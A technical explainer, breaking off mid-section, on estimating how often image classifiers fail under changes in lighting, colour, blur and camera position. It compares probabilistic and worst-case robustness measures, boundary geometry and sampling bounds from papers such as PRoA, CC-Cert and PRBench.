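# Estimating How Often Neural Networks Fail Under Changes in Lighting, Colour and Camera Position

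## What is being measured when the lighting or the camera changes?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "stop sign". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled pictures. The network receives the picture as a grid of numbers. In an ordinary colour photograph, each pixel has three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, so even a tiny picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers.

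The network outputs one score per label. A last step called softmax usually makes the scores positive and makes them add up to one, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. If the scores are 0.80 for "truck", 0.15 for "car" and 0.05 for "ship", the answer is "truck". Engineers often call these scores probabilities, but they don't measure how often the answer would change if the lighting changed, because each score is computed from one fixed picture and is the same on every run.

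Robustness is the general term for keeping the right answer when conditions change. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual definition to international standards. The draft standard ISO/IEC 25059, for instance, defines it as how far an AI system keeps its level of performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can measure performance under all circumstances, so to get a number, an assessor has to decide which changes count, how strong they may be, how likely each one is, and what counts as a failure.

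### Additive and functional perturbations

An additive perturbation adds a separate small number to each pixel value. The picture x becomes x + v, where v is the list of added numbers. Researchers usually limit v with a norm, which measures its size. Limiting the maximum norm, for example, caps how large any entry can be. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained networks, uses a cap of 0.03 in many of its tests, on a scale where full brightness is 1, which is about 8 levels out of 255.

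A functional perturbation applies one function with a few parameters to the whole image. A rotation, for example, is described by one angle, although it may change nearly every pixel value. In *PRoA* (short for Probabilistic Robustness Assessment, also the name of their method), Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) write the perturbation as F_θ(x). The perturbation parameter θ sets the strength of the change, and the parameter range Θ is the set of values θ can take. Their motivating example is a self-driving car whose camera shakes on a bumpy road and takes rotated or blurred pictures.

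A limit on pixel differences is a poor measure of such changes. Brightening a picture by 30 levels exceeds an 8-level limit almost fourfold, yet a person could still easily name the object. Random noise of 30 levels per pixel is far more noticeable. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) explain that when all pixels change together, edges and shading survive, so the change can be larger before anyone notices.

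### The functions, one by one

For brightness and contrast, PRoA uses two parameters, a shift θ_b and a relative change of contrast θ_c:

F(x) = min(max((1 + θ_c) · x + θ_b, 0), 255)

The minimum and maximum clip the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 255 becomes 255, because an image file cannot store other values. Three pixel values show the effect. The second setting is the darkest in PRoA's range, which allows each parameter to vary by 30% in either direction; 30% of the full scale is 76.5 levels.

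| Setting | Pixel at 50 | Pixel at 120 | Pixel at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ_c = 0.2, θ_b = 30 | 90 | 174 | 255 (270 before clipping) |
| θ_c = −0.3, θ_b = −76.5 | 0 (−41.5 before clipping) | 7.5 | 63.5 |

Clipping destroys information. Under the first setting, pixels at 200 and 230 both end at 255, so the difference between them cannot be recovered.

Papers can use the same name for different functions. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) defines brightness and contrast changes as e^k · (x + b), which adds first, then multiplies, and never clips. With a factor of 1.2 and a shift of 30, this formula turns a pixel value of 50 into 96. PRoA's formula gives 90 because it multiplies first, although the paper's text describes adding first. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) clips, and Li and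 colleagues acknowledge that this makes a one-to-one comparison of the results difficult.

Hue and saturation need a change of coordinates. Software first converts each pixel from red, green and blue to hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how far the colour is from grey) and brightness. PRoA then turns the wheel or stretches the saturation:

new hue = (hue + θ_h) mod 2π

new saturation = min(max((1 + θ_s) · saturation, 0), 1)

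Hue wraps around at 360°, so shifting a magenta at 300° by 90° turns it into an orange at 30°. For saturation, PRoA multiplies the original value by one plus the parameter, while Mohapatra and colleagues add the parameter to it. With a parameter of 0.3, a pixel with saturation 0.4 therefore ends at 0.52 in PRoA and 0.70 in Mohapatra and colleagues' paper.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings. The weight at a distance of k pixels is

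G(k) = exp(−k² / 2θ_g) / √(2πθ_g)

where θ_g is the squared radius of the blur. Take a single white pixel (255) in a black row and set θ_g = 1. The white pixel drops to about 102, its two neighbours rise to about 62, and the next two to about 14. Software repeats the operation along the columns. Li and colleagues use a convenient property of this function: blurring with α and then with β gives the same picture as blurring once with α + β.

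Rotation, translation and scaling move pixels about. Software usually runs the calculation backwards, asking of each position (u, v) in the new picture, measured from the centre, which point of the old picture belongs there:

- rotation by θ_r: (u cos θ_r − v sin θ_r, u sin θ_r + v cos θ_r), with the signs depending on the direction of the turn;
- translation by (t₁, t₂): (u − t₁, v − t₂);
- scaling by a factor s: (u/s, v/s).

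PRoA packs all three into one two-by-three matrix. The source point rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so the software has to interpolate. In bilinear interpolation, if the point lies a fraction a of the way from the left column to the right one and a fraction b of the way from the upper row to the lower one, the new value is

(1−a)(1−b) · upper left + a(1−b) · upper right + (1−a)b · lower left + ab · lower right

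A point halfway between a black and a white column gets the value 127.5, a grey that may not appear in the original. This is why, as Li and colleagues point out, rotating a picture twice by 15° does not give quite the same result as rotating it once by 30°. Rotation also leaves empty corners, which Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) fill with black in *CC-Cert*, whereas a real camera that tilts would record more of the scene there. All these functions alter an existing picture and are only models of what a moving camera or a setting sun would do.

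These are the ranges PRoA uses for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes:

| Change | Parameter | Range in PRoA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle | −35° to 35° |
| Translation | shift, horizontal and vertical | up to 30% of the picture's width |
| Scaling | size factor | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Hue | turn of the colour wheel | ±π/2 with the results, ±π/3 in the appendix |
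| Saturation | relative change | ±30% with the results, ±50% in the appendix |
| Brightness and contrast | shift and relative change | ±30% each |
| Gaussian blur | squared radius | 0 to 9 |

The two double entries are inconsistencies in the paper. They matter more than an ordinary misprint because the probability of failure over a third of a turn of the colour wheel (±π/3) is a different quantity from the probability over half a turn (±π/2).

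### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness for one image

Take one picture x whose true label is k*. The network has worst-case robustness at x if

for every θ in Θ, the network's label for F_θ(x) is k*.

A single angle at which the network fails is enough to break the property, however unusual that angle is, and testing many angles cannot prove that the property holds. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of testing a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90°. Even if the network is right at 30° and at 30.00009°, it may be wrong at an angle in between. Shifts by whole pixels are an exception because there are finitely many of them. On a picture 32 pixels wide, shifts of up to 9 pixels in each direction make 361 cases, and a computer can test them all.

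Probabilistic robustness starts from a different question. It needs one more ingredient, the perturbation distribution D, which says how probable the different values of θ are. The failure probability at x is then

p(x) = P(the network's label for F_θ(x) is not k*), with θ drawn from D,

and the probabilistic robustness of the network at x is 1 − p(x). If rotations between −35° and 35° are all equally likely and the network errs on angles that add up to 7° of those 70°, then p(x) = 10%. Where D should come from is a hard question with a section of its own.

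Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, put the same idea in a more general form. They take the network's raw scores z before softmax and define

s(x) = the largest value of z_i − z_c over all labels i other than c.

A negative s means that the network scores label c above every other label, and s ≥ 0 counts as a failure. The failure probability is the integral of the input distribution over the region where s ≥ 0. Webb and colleagues set c to the network's prediction for the unchanged image, while PRoA uses the true label. The two choices agree whenever the network classifies the unchanged image correctly.

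An assessor who does not need p(x) to be zero sets a tolerance τ, the largest acceptable failure probability, and checks whether p(x) is below it. PRoA uses 5% throughout. Zhang and colleagues write in PRoA that probabilistic and worst-case robustness are "equivalent" (their quotation marks) when τ = 0. Taken literally, their condition p(x) < τ cannot hold at τ = 0, since no probability is negative. Even p(x) = 0 is slightly weaker than worst-case robustness. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) observe in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that a condition of this type still allows failures on a set of probability zero, such as one exact angle out of a continuous range.

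That gap is narrow in practice. If the scores vary continuously with θ and a wrong label outscores all others at one angle, it also does so at all angles close enough to that one, and any distribution that covers these angles gives them positive probability. A failure can have probability exactly zero only if scores tie or rounding makes them jump. But the positive probability may be only one in a billion, in which case no practical number of random draws would reveal the failure.

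### From one image to a test set

Researchers repeat the calculation over a test set and summarise the results, because a single picture is little evidence of how a network performs overall. Zhang and colleagues report two measures in PRBench. The first is the average of 1 − p(x) over the pictures. The second, which they take from Robey and colleagues, is the share of pictures whose failure probability is within the tolerance.

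Two networks can score the same on the first measure and differently on the second. Suppose network A has a failure probability of 4% on each of ten pictures, while network B never fails on nine of them and fails 40% of the time on the tenth. Both average 96%. At a tolerance of 5%, the share of pictures within the tolerance is 100% for A and 90% for B. At a tolerance of 1%, A drops to zero and B stays at 90%. The average suits someone who cares about the total number of errors. The share is more informative for someone worried that the network is unreliable on a particular kind of scene, who should also want to know which picture B fails on.

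PRBench reports results for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and uniform additive noise of up to 0.03. The average is 97.64%, but the share of pictures within tolerance falls as the tolerance tightens, from 95.04% at a tolerance of 10% to 93.48% at 5% and 89.82% at 1%.

These percentages cover only pictures that the network classifies correctly before any change. Zhang and colleagues defend this restriction in PRBench on the ground that a network which sticks to a wrong label through every perturbation is not robust in any useful sense, and they report that the code released by Robey and colleagues appears to include such pictures. Pautov and colleagues deal with the problem in another way. Their probabilistically certified accuracy is

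(number of pictures with the right label and an upper bound on p(x) below the tolerance) ÷ (number of all test pictures).

A picture that the network misclassifies before any change stays in the denominator and counts as a failure. The ResNet-18 above classifies 94.85% of the unchanged pictures correctly, so its 93.48% at the 5% tolerance becomes about 88.7% of all pictures. Pautov and colleagues count a picture only if their upper bound on its failure probability is low. This bound can be too cautious, so the count can leave out a picture whose true failure probability is low.

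### Tolerance and confidence

For a given network, picture, parameter range and distribution, p(x) is a fixed number, but in general nobody can compute it exactly. The assessor therefore estimates it by drawing random values of θ, running the network on the perturbed pictures and counting errors. By chance, the sample may contain unusually few errors. A second probability, δ, is the largest chance the assessor accepts of drawing a sample that makes the reported bound false. The confidence is 1 − δ.

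Suppose an assessor sets a tolerance of 5% and approves a picture if 59 random perturbations in a row produce no error. A network with a true failure probability of exactly 5% passes this test with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so δ, the chance of a wrong approval, is also roughly 5%. Requiring 180 error-free perturbations instead cuts δ to about one in 10,000. The tolerance is still 5%, so the stricter test gives much more confidence in the same modest claim, that fewer than one perturbation in twenty causes an error.

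PRoA's formal definition of probabilistic robustness nests the two probabilities:

P( p(x) < τ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and it places the outer probability, like the inner one, over the perturbed pictures. That cannot be what the authors mean. The inner probability has already averaged over all perturbations, so p(x) < τ is either true or false and nothing random remains for the outer probability to act on. Later in the paper, where Zhang and colleagues derive the test itself, the outer probability runs over the assessor's samples, and there the statement makes sense. It is clearer as two statements:

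- The property of the network: p(x) < τ.
- The guarantee on the assessment: if the assessor repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh samples, it would report p(x) < τ wrongly in at most a share δ of the repetitions.

Pautov and colleagues keep the failure probability separate from the confidence in its estimate by using a definition that contains only the probability over perturbations. Some of PRoA's experiments run at δ = 10⁻³⁰, which means near-certainty that the failure probability is below 5%, not near-certainty that the network is safe.

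### The assumption that the label stays correct

Each of these definitions compares the network's answer with the same label k* for every θ in the range Θ. PRoA therefore assumes that a person would give the picture the same label for every θ in Θ. The paper does not test this assumption on human viewers.

Whether a transformation preserves the true label depends on its range. Pautov and colleagues rotate handwritten digits by up to 50° in either direction, and most readers would still recognise a 6. Over a full turn, however, the 6 becomes a 9. If people start to read it as a 9 once it has turned by more than 135° in either direction, those angles make up a quarter of the circle. A classifier that answers exactly as people do then has a "failure probability" of 25%, while one that always returns 6 has a perfect score. Under worst-case robustness, any classifier that agrees with people fails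 if the true label changes at even one angle in the range.

Hue has the same weakness. Red sits at 0° on the colour wheel and yellow at 60°, so even the smaller of PRoA's two hue ranges can turn a red traffic light yellow. That hardly matters for distinguishing ships from horses, but it would invalidate the assessment of a network that classifies traffic lights.

Enough dimming removes all the evidence in a picture. In the lightness function of Mohapatra and colleagues, a lightness of 0 turns any picture black. PRoA's range is too mild to black out a daylight picture, but it can black out a night photograph. At the darkest combination of brightness and contrast in that range, every pixel value up to 109 becomes 0. If no value in a night photograph exceeds 50, and the assessor draws brightness and contrast uniformly from the range, about 17% of the draws turn the photograph completely black.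 A network must give every completely black image the same answer, which can be right for only one class. For a photograph of any other class, the failure probability is therefore at least about 17%, however good the network, so the network cannot meet a 5% tolerance on that photograph. This minimum is due to the range and not the classifier, so an assessor may have to set the range separately for different kinds of picture.

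### Where the terms come from

The probabilistic and functional views developed separately. Formal verification checks whether any violating input exists. In late 2018, Webb and colleagues proposed using the probability of a violation instead. For example, they argue that perfect robustness is almost certainly unattainable for a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle, but that a manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. Their framework accepts any input distribution, although their experiments concern additive perturbations and an aircraft collision-avoidance network.

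A few months later Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced the term "probabilistic robustness", though in a different sense from the later one. They draw two inputs from the distribution of real inputs and consider only pairs that are close together. The network passes if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the distance between its two outputs is at most k times the distance between the inputs. The definition does not depend on a particular picture or a correct label. The paper was a short proposal, and they had not yet finished implementing their algorithm.

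The term "functional" comes from the literature on attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi searched for a single recolouring function that would make a classifier fail when applied to every pixel, and this cut the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network to 3.0%. By their definition, pixels that have the same colour before the change must have the same colour after it. Changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation meet this condition, but rotation and blur do not, because a pixel's new value depends on its position. They classed spatial changes separately. PRoA's definition drops the restriction and so includes rotation as a functional perturbation.

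PRoA combined the two lines of work in 2022. Its claim to be the first work to certify probabilistic robustness against functional perturbations is too strong, because CC-Cert had already covered rotation, translation, scaling, brightness and contrast in September 2021, each with randomly drawn parameters. PRoA cites CC-Cert but groups it with methods that focus on additive perturbations.

The mixed ancestry also left the symbols in disorder, and δ is the worst offender:

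| Work | Symbol for the tolerance | Meaning of δ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, PRoA | τ | accepted chance of a misleading sample; in one passage, the additive perturbation |
| Pautov and colleagues, CC-Cert | ε | a constant in the calculation of the bound, set to 0.9 |
| Robey and colleagues | ρ | the perturbation itself |
| Mangal and colleagues | ε | the largest distance between two inputs |
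| Zhang and colleagues, PRBench | ρ | the perturbation itself |

Functional perturbations have been studied less than additive noise. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists fifteen entries on measuring probabilistic robustness. Twelve use additive noise, one alters the characters of a text, and only two, PRoA and CC-Cert, change pictures as a tilted camera or a darker scene would. Much of what researchers know about failure probabilities therefore comes from studies of additive noise.

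## Why can a network have a nearby failure and still almost never fail at random?

Robey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with additive noise that could change every pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. When they drew the noise at random, the network's probability of failure was at most 1% on 88.55% of the test pictures. When an algorithm searched for a harmful change within the same limit, the network got only 0.71% of the pictures right. Nearly every picture therefore had a failure close by, but on most pictures random noise almost never caused one. This difference comes mostly from the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions.

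### A flat boundary

We can treat a picture as a point in a space with one axis for each pixel value. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the space has n = 150,528 axes. The decision boundary is the surface where the network's answer changes. We assume that this surface is flat and lies at distance d from the picture, and that the network is wrong everywhere beyond it.

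Now add Gaussian noise, which means an independent random number v_i for each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let w be the direction of length one that points from the picture straight at the boundary. The noisy picture lies beyond the boundary exactly when

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n > d.

A sum of independent Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian. This one has mean 0 and variance σ²(w₁² + … + w_n²), which equals σ² because w has length one. So

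failure probability = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The number of pixels has dropped out.

The length of the noise depends on the number of dimensions, n. The squares of the v_i add up to about nσ², so a typical noise vector has length √n · σ, here about 388σ, and nearly every draw is within 2σ of that length. A boundary at 3σ is about 129 times closer to the picture than a typical noisy copy, yet the noise crosses it only 0.13% of the time. Almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, and the part that points towards it is only about σ in size.

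A search algorithm can put the whole change into the direction w, where a length of 3σ is enough to cause a failure. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of that length alters each pixel value by less than 1% of σ. If σ is 8 levels, the random noise is visible as grain, while the directed change averages about 0.06 of a level per pixel value.

| Distance to a flat boundary | Failure probability |
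|---|---|
| 1σ | 15.9% |
| 2σ | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 0.13% |
| 4σ | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 6σ | 1 in a billion |

This result depends on the boundary being flat. If it were a sphere of radius 3σ around the picture, the nearest failure would be just as close, but practically every noisy copy would fail, since the noise is 388σ long. If the failures filled only a tiny pocket at distance 3σ, random noise would practically never hit them. The distance alone doesn't determine the failure rate, so researchers had to find out what the boundaries of trained networks look like.

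### How flat are real boundaries?

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied how far an input must move in a random direction before its label changes. In n dimensions, a random direction has only about 1/√n of its length along w, the direction of the shortest path to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the distance is therefore about √n times the shortest distance. They also studied an attacker who is given m random directions and can choose the worst combination of them, which reduces the distance to about √(n/m) times the shortest. If m is 1% of n, the factor is only 10, so noise that is mostly random and only slightly directed can still be dangerous.

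Their proof allows some curvature in the boundary. They measure it by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it, and the theorem requires the ball's radius to be at least 5n/m times the distance to the nearest failure. For 1% of the directions, the radius must be at least 500 times that distance. The condition is very demanding for a single random direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions, where the radius must be over 750,000 times that distance.

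The measured distances were close to the predicted ones, averaging between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction on four networks of the time. Two were small networks for digits and CIFAR-10, and two were larger ones for ImageNet (a big collection of photographs). The tests ranged from using all directions to using 1% of them. For completely random noise, Fawzi and colleagues gave an example picture and some plots of the boundary, which is weaker evidence.

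Three years later Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran the formula backwards. If a network errs on a share μ of noisy copies, a flat boundary must lie at

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, on a scale where full brightness is 1, the nearest failure should be 0.23 from the clean picture. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Researchers tested this prediction by finding the noise level that produced 1% errors for each test picture, then using an attack to search for the nearest failure. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance they found was close to the prediction for most pictures. They concluded that nearby failures are unsurprising in networks that make mistakes in noise.

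One part of their argument needs no assumption about the network. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a flat boundary keeps noisy copies as far from failure as any shape with the same error rate can. So if a share μ of the noisy copies fail, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. The converse does not hold, so a network can have nearby failures that random noise rarely hits.

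Some of their cases break the pattern. Adversarial training (training on inputs that an algorithm has perturbed to raise the error) made a digit classifier more resistant to small directed changes but no more resistant to random noise. In another case, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph at σ = 0.08 were labelled "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that label were flat, this rate would put it at a distance of 0.246, and a search aimed at the label found a failure at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. A flat boundary that close would give the wrong label to 38% of the noisy copies. Either this picture was much more fragile in noise than the poodle figure suggests, or its boundary with "indri" was far from flat.

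The formula holds for any classifier with a flat boundary, but these networks are old, so an assessor would have to check whether a current network's boundary is also flat.

### Rotations and shifts have nowhere to hide a failure

Random noise almost always misses the boundary because it spreads over 150,528 directions, and only the part along one of them moves the image toward the boundary. A rotation has only one parameter, so its failure probability depends on how much of the range of angles causes failures.

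Suppose all rotations between −35° and 35° are equally likely, and the failing angle nearest to zero is 20°. If the network fails at every angle from 20° to 35° and nowhere else, it fails on 15° of the 70° range, or 21% of rotations. If it fails only between 20° and 20.1°, the nearest failure is still at 20°, but the failure rate is 0.14%.

Adding parameters widens the gap, though slowly. If the failures fill a block that covers a tenth of each parameter's range, the failure probability is 10% with one parameter, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. With one parameter for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, it would be 10 to the power of −3,072.

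Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured both worst-case and random failures for rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width. These changes have only three parameters, so they could try a grid of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations on every picture. The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

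| Data | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst of 775 on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

The CIFAR-10 network fails on 39% of random changes, so it is not an example of a network that almost never fails at random. Ten tries are enough to make it fail on most pictures. If anything, the grid figures make the network look more robust than it is, because a grid with angles 2° apart can miss failures.

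The averages also hide large differences between pictures. If every ImageNet picture had the same failure probability, 36.61%, only about 1% of them would survive ten random changes (0.6339¹⁰), but 47.83% did. So the network was reliable on many pictures and very unreliable on many others. About 16% of pictures, the difference between the last two columns, survived ten random changes but failed under at least one change in the grid. The question in this section's title does apply to those pictures, even with three parameters.

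Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles at which the network failed and found them in scattered patches rather than in one block at the far end of the range. The usual attack works poorly on this pattern because it follows the slope of the network's loss uphill. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy only to 62.69%, slightly higher than under a single random change. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that a grid search finds worse rotations and shifts than following the slope does, and that the search is computationally feasible because there are only three parameters.

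These results are for networks that had seen few or no rotated pictures in training. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training raised grid accuracy to 58.90% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.90% on ImageNet. Training against additive attacks gave little protection against rotations and shifts. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 6.02% on the grid, and it was slightly less accurate than the standard network under a random rotation and shift.

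### Measures between the average and the worst case

Several researchers have proposed measures between the two extremes. Most of these use the loss, a number that rises as the network's score for the right label falls. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of that score, so a score of 67% gives a loss of 0.4 and a score of 2% gives about 4.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use the q-norm of the loss:

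(average of loss^q)^(1/q).

At q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q grows, the large losses dominate, and in the limit only the largest one counts. Rice and colleagues argue that the worst case gives too much weight to vanishingly small regions, while the average can miss regions that are small but not negligible. The worst case is not meaningful for Gaussian noise, because the noise has no upper limit and can turn any picture into any other.

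Robey and colleagues start from the tolerance τ instead. Their essential supremum at level τ is the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u with probability at most τ. It is the largest loss that remains after discarding the worst fraction τ of the perturbations. Because it is hard to optimise, they train with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the loss over the worst fraction τ. They label CVaR by 1 − τ, so CVaR₀.₉₅ averages the worst 5%.

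Here are ten equally likely perturbations of one picture, with the losses

0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.5, 4.0,

where the network's answer is wrong on the last two.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Failure probability | 20% |
| Average loss (q = 1) | 0.70 |
| q-norm, q = 2 | 1.36 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 3.18 |
| q-norm, q = 100 | 3.91 |
| Essential supremum, τ = 20% | 0.40 |
| Essential supremum, τ = 10% | 1.50 |
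| CVaR, worst 20% | 2.75 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 4.00 |
| Largest loss | 4.00 |

The essential supremum at 20% is lower than the average, so "between average and worst case" does not quite describe it. It also does not depend on how bad the discarded losses are. If the last loss were 40 instead of 4, the essential supremum at 20% would stay at 0.40, while the CVaR of the worst 20% would rise from 2.75 to 20.75.

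CVaR is a useful cautious test because it is never smaller than the VaR at the same τ. A loss below 0.69 means that the right label has more than half of the total score, so the answer is right. If the CVaR of the worst 5% is below 0.69, the failure probability is at most 5%. The reverse does not hold. In the example, the failure probability is exactly 20%, but the CVaR of the worst 20% is far above 0.69.

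Robey and colleagues object that q has no clear meaning for robustness, whereas τ does. A rough rule helps interpret q. If a loss L occurs with probability p and all other losses are negligible, the q-norm is about L · p^(1/q). For a one-in-a-million event, this is 25% of L at q = 10 and 87% at q = 100. So q determines how rare a loss can be and still noticeably affect the measure.

The experiments of Rice and colleagues on CIFAR-10 bring out the contrast between noise and functional perturbations. These are their figures for a network with standard training:

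| Perturbation | Average loss | q = 1,000 | Largest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, up to 0.03 per pixel value | 0.453 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Flips, rotations up to 10°, rescaling, cropping | 0.444 | 4.889 | 5.625 |

The measure at q = 1,000 comes close to the largest loss for flips, rotations and the rest, but reaches only 28% of it for additive noise. Under the rough rule, a peak that shrinks this much would need a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. That number shouldn't be taken literally, since the real losses have more than two levels and the sampling method may have missed part of the peak. The ratio in the second row may also be too high, because its largest loss comes from the same kind of sampling and may be too low. Even so, the geometry predicts this difference between additive noise and the other changes.

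### The argument over attackers and chance

If a pothole tilts a camera to the one angle at which a network fails, it does so by chance. Zhao argues that when nobody is trying to cause errors, it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold, and a worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary.

Robey and colleagues add that worst-case robustness can reduce accuracy. In a simple problem they analyse, with two classes of Gaussian data, a classifier that must be right on every perturbation up to a given length ε loses some accuracy, however many dimensions there are. If it may fail on a small fixed share of perturbations, the loss shrinks towards zero as the dimensions increase. This is because, in 150,528 dimensions, a flat boundary only has to be about 0.006ε away for the classifier to be right on 99% of random perturbations up to length ε, compared with the full ε for it to be right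 on all of them.

The first reason to consider the worst case is that attackers exist. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) expect attackers wherever someone gains from an error, as with spam filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. Self-driving cars are a weaker example because, as the researchers concede in a footnote, attackers may have little financial motive to harm them.

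Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, accept that attackers matter but doubt that they would use tiny additive changes. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches have to get past software that recognises the broadcast. They crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. These are large functional perturbations, and we can learn little about them from a worst-case result for invisible noise.

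Carlini and colleagues also give a reason to search for failures adversarially even when there is no attacker. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a one-in-a-billion failure. If a capable adversary searches hard and finds nothing, that is strong evidence that random changes won't cause a failure either. Failures this rare can still matter. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes a billion in a little over 9,000 hours, and a fleet of 10,000 cars with one camera each takes that many in less than an hour.

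This argument depends on how well the search finds failures. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) defends the search as a workable substitute for the true worst case, but warns that a result against one fixed attack is relevant only if that attack would find the failures that exist. The slope-following attack on rotated CIFAR-10 pictures misses many of them. An assessor who relied on it would have reported a worst-case accuracy of 62.69% when the true figure was at most 2.80%.

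A more troubling objection to the probabilistic measure is that a network can have a low average failure rate and still always fail under a particular condition. Suppose brightness shifts between −30% and 30% are equally likely and the network fails at every shift below −28%. Its failure probability is 2/60, or 3.3%, so it passes at a tolerance of 5%. But if a faulty camera gets stuck at −29%, the network fails on every picture it takes. The calculation treats each picture as a new random draw, but a camera that has slipped in its mount, or a road at dusk, produces the same shift thousands of times in a row.

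The probabilistic measure can still reveal the dark failures if the assessor reports dark, normal and bright pictures separately, but someone has to think of that division beforehand. A search over the whole range would find those failures without it, but would give the same warning for a harmless failure at a single angle. At least with one to three parameters, it is sensible to use both methods and to check how wide the failing region is and where it lies.

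Researchers usually average worst-case results over a test set, which can also hide differences between pictures. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that 90% accuracy under attack "says nothing about the samples that are the easiest to attack". In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues computed how large an additive change to each picture the network provably withstands. For 11 of 12 digit classifiers, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of unusually robust pictures. Two networks with the same accuracy at one limit on the size of the change can therefore differ a lot at a slightly higher limit.

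The two camps' concerns also overlap, because attackers can exploit random failures. Ford and colleagues argue that a network which still makes errors on randomly corrupted pictures cannot be secure. An attacker who knows nothing about the network and can only try k random perturbations succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the failure probability. With ten tries, the attacker succeeds about 40% of the time at p = 5%, the tolerance PRoA uses, and about 1% of the time at p = 0.1%.

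## How is a failure probability estimated from random samples?

If an assessor draws n values of θ from the perturbation distribution and the network gets k of the perturbed pictures wrong, the simplest estimate of p(x) is the sample mean, k/n. Statisticians call this simple Monte Carlo sampling, and Zhao lists it as the basis of PRoA and CC-Cert.

The estimate varies between samples with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true failure probability and n is the number of draws. For p = 5% and n = 1,000, that is 0.7 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels or parameters, so 1,000 draws are as informative for a rotation with one parameter as for noise with 3,072. It holds only if the draws are independent and the network's output for one picture doesn't depend on the other pictures in the batch.

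### Bounds for a fixed number of samples

An assessor who wants to approve a picture needs an upper limit on p(x), and the sample mean alone doesn't provide one. Hoeffding's inequality does. It holds for the average of any independent values between 0 and 1:

P( |k/n − p(x)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ, with ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Suppose 30 of 1,000 perturbations cause an error, an observed rate of 3%, and the assessor sets δ = 10⁻⁴. Then ε is 7.0 percentage points, so the upper limit is 10.0%.

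The limit is so high because Hoeffding's inequality gives the same width whatever the failure probability. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is highest, at 0.25, when both answers are equally likely. At a failure probability of 5% the variance is 0.0475, less than a fifth of that, but the width given by the inequality doesn't shrink to reflect this.

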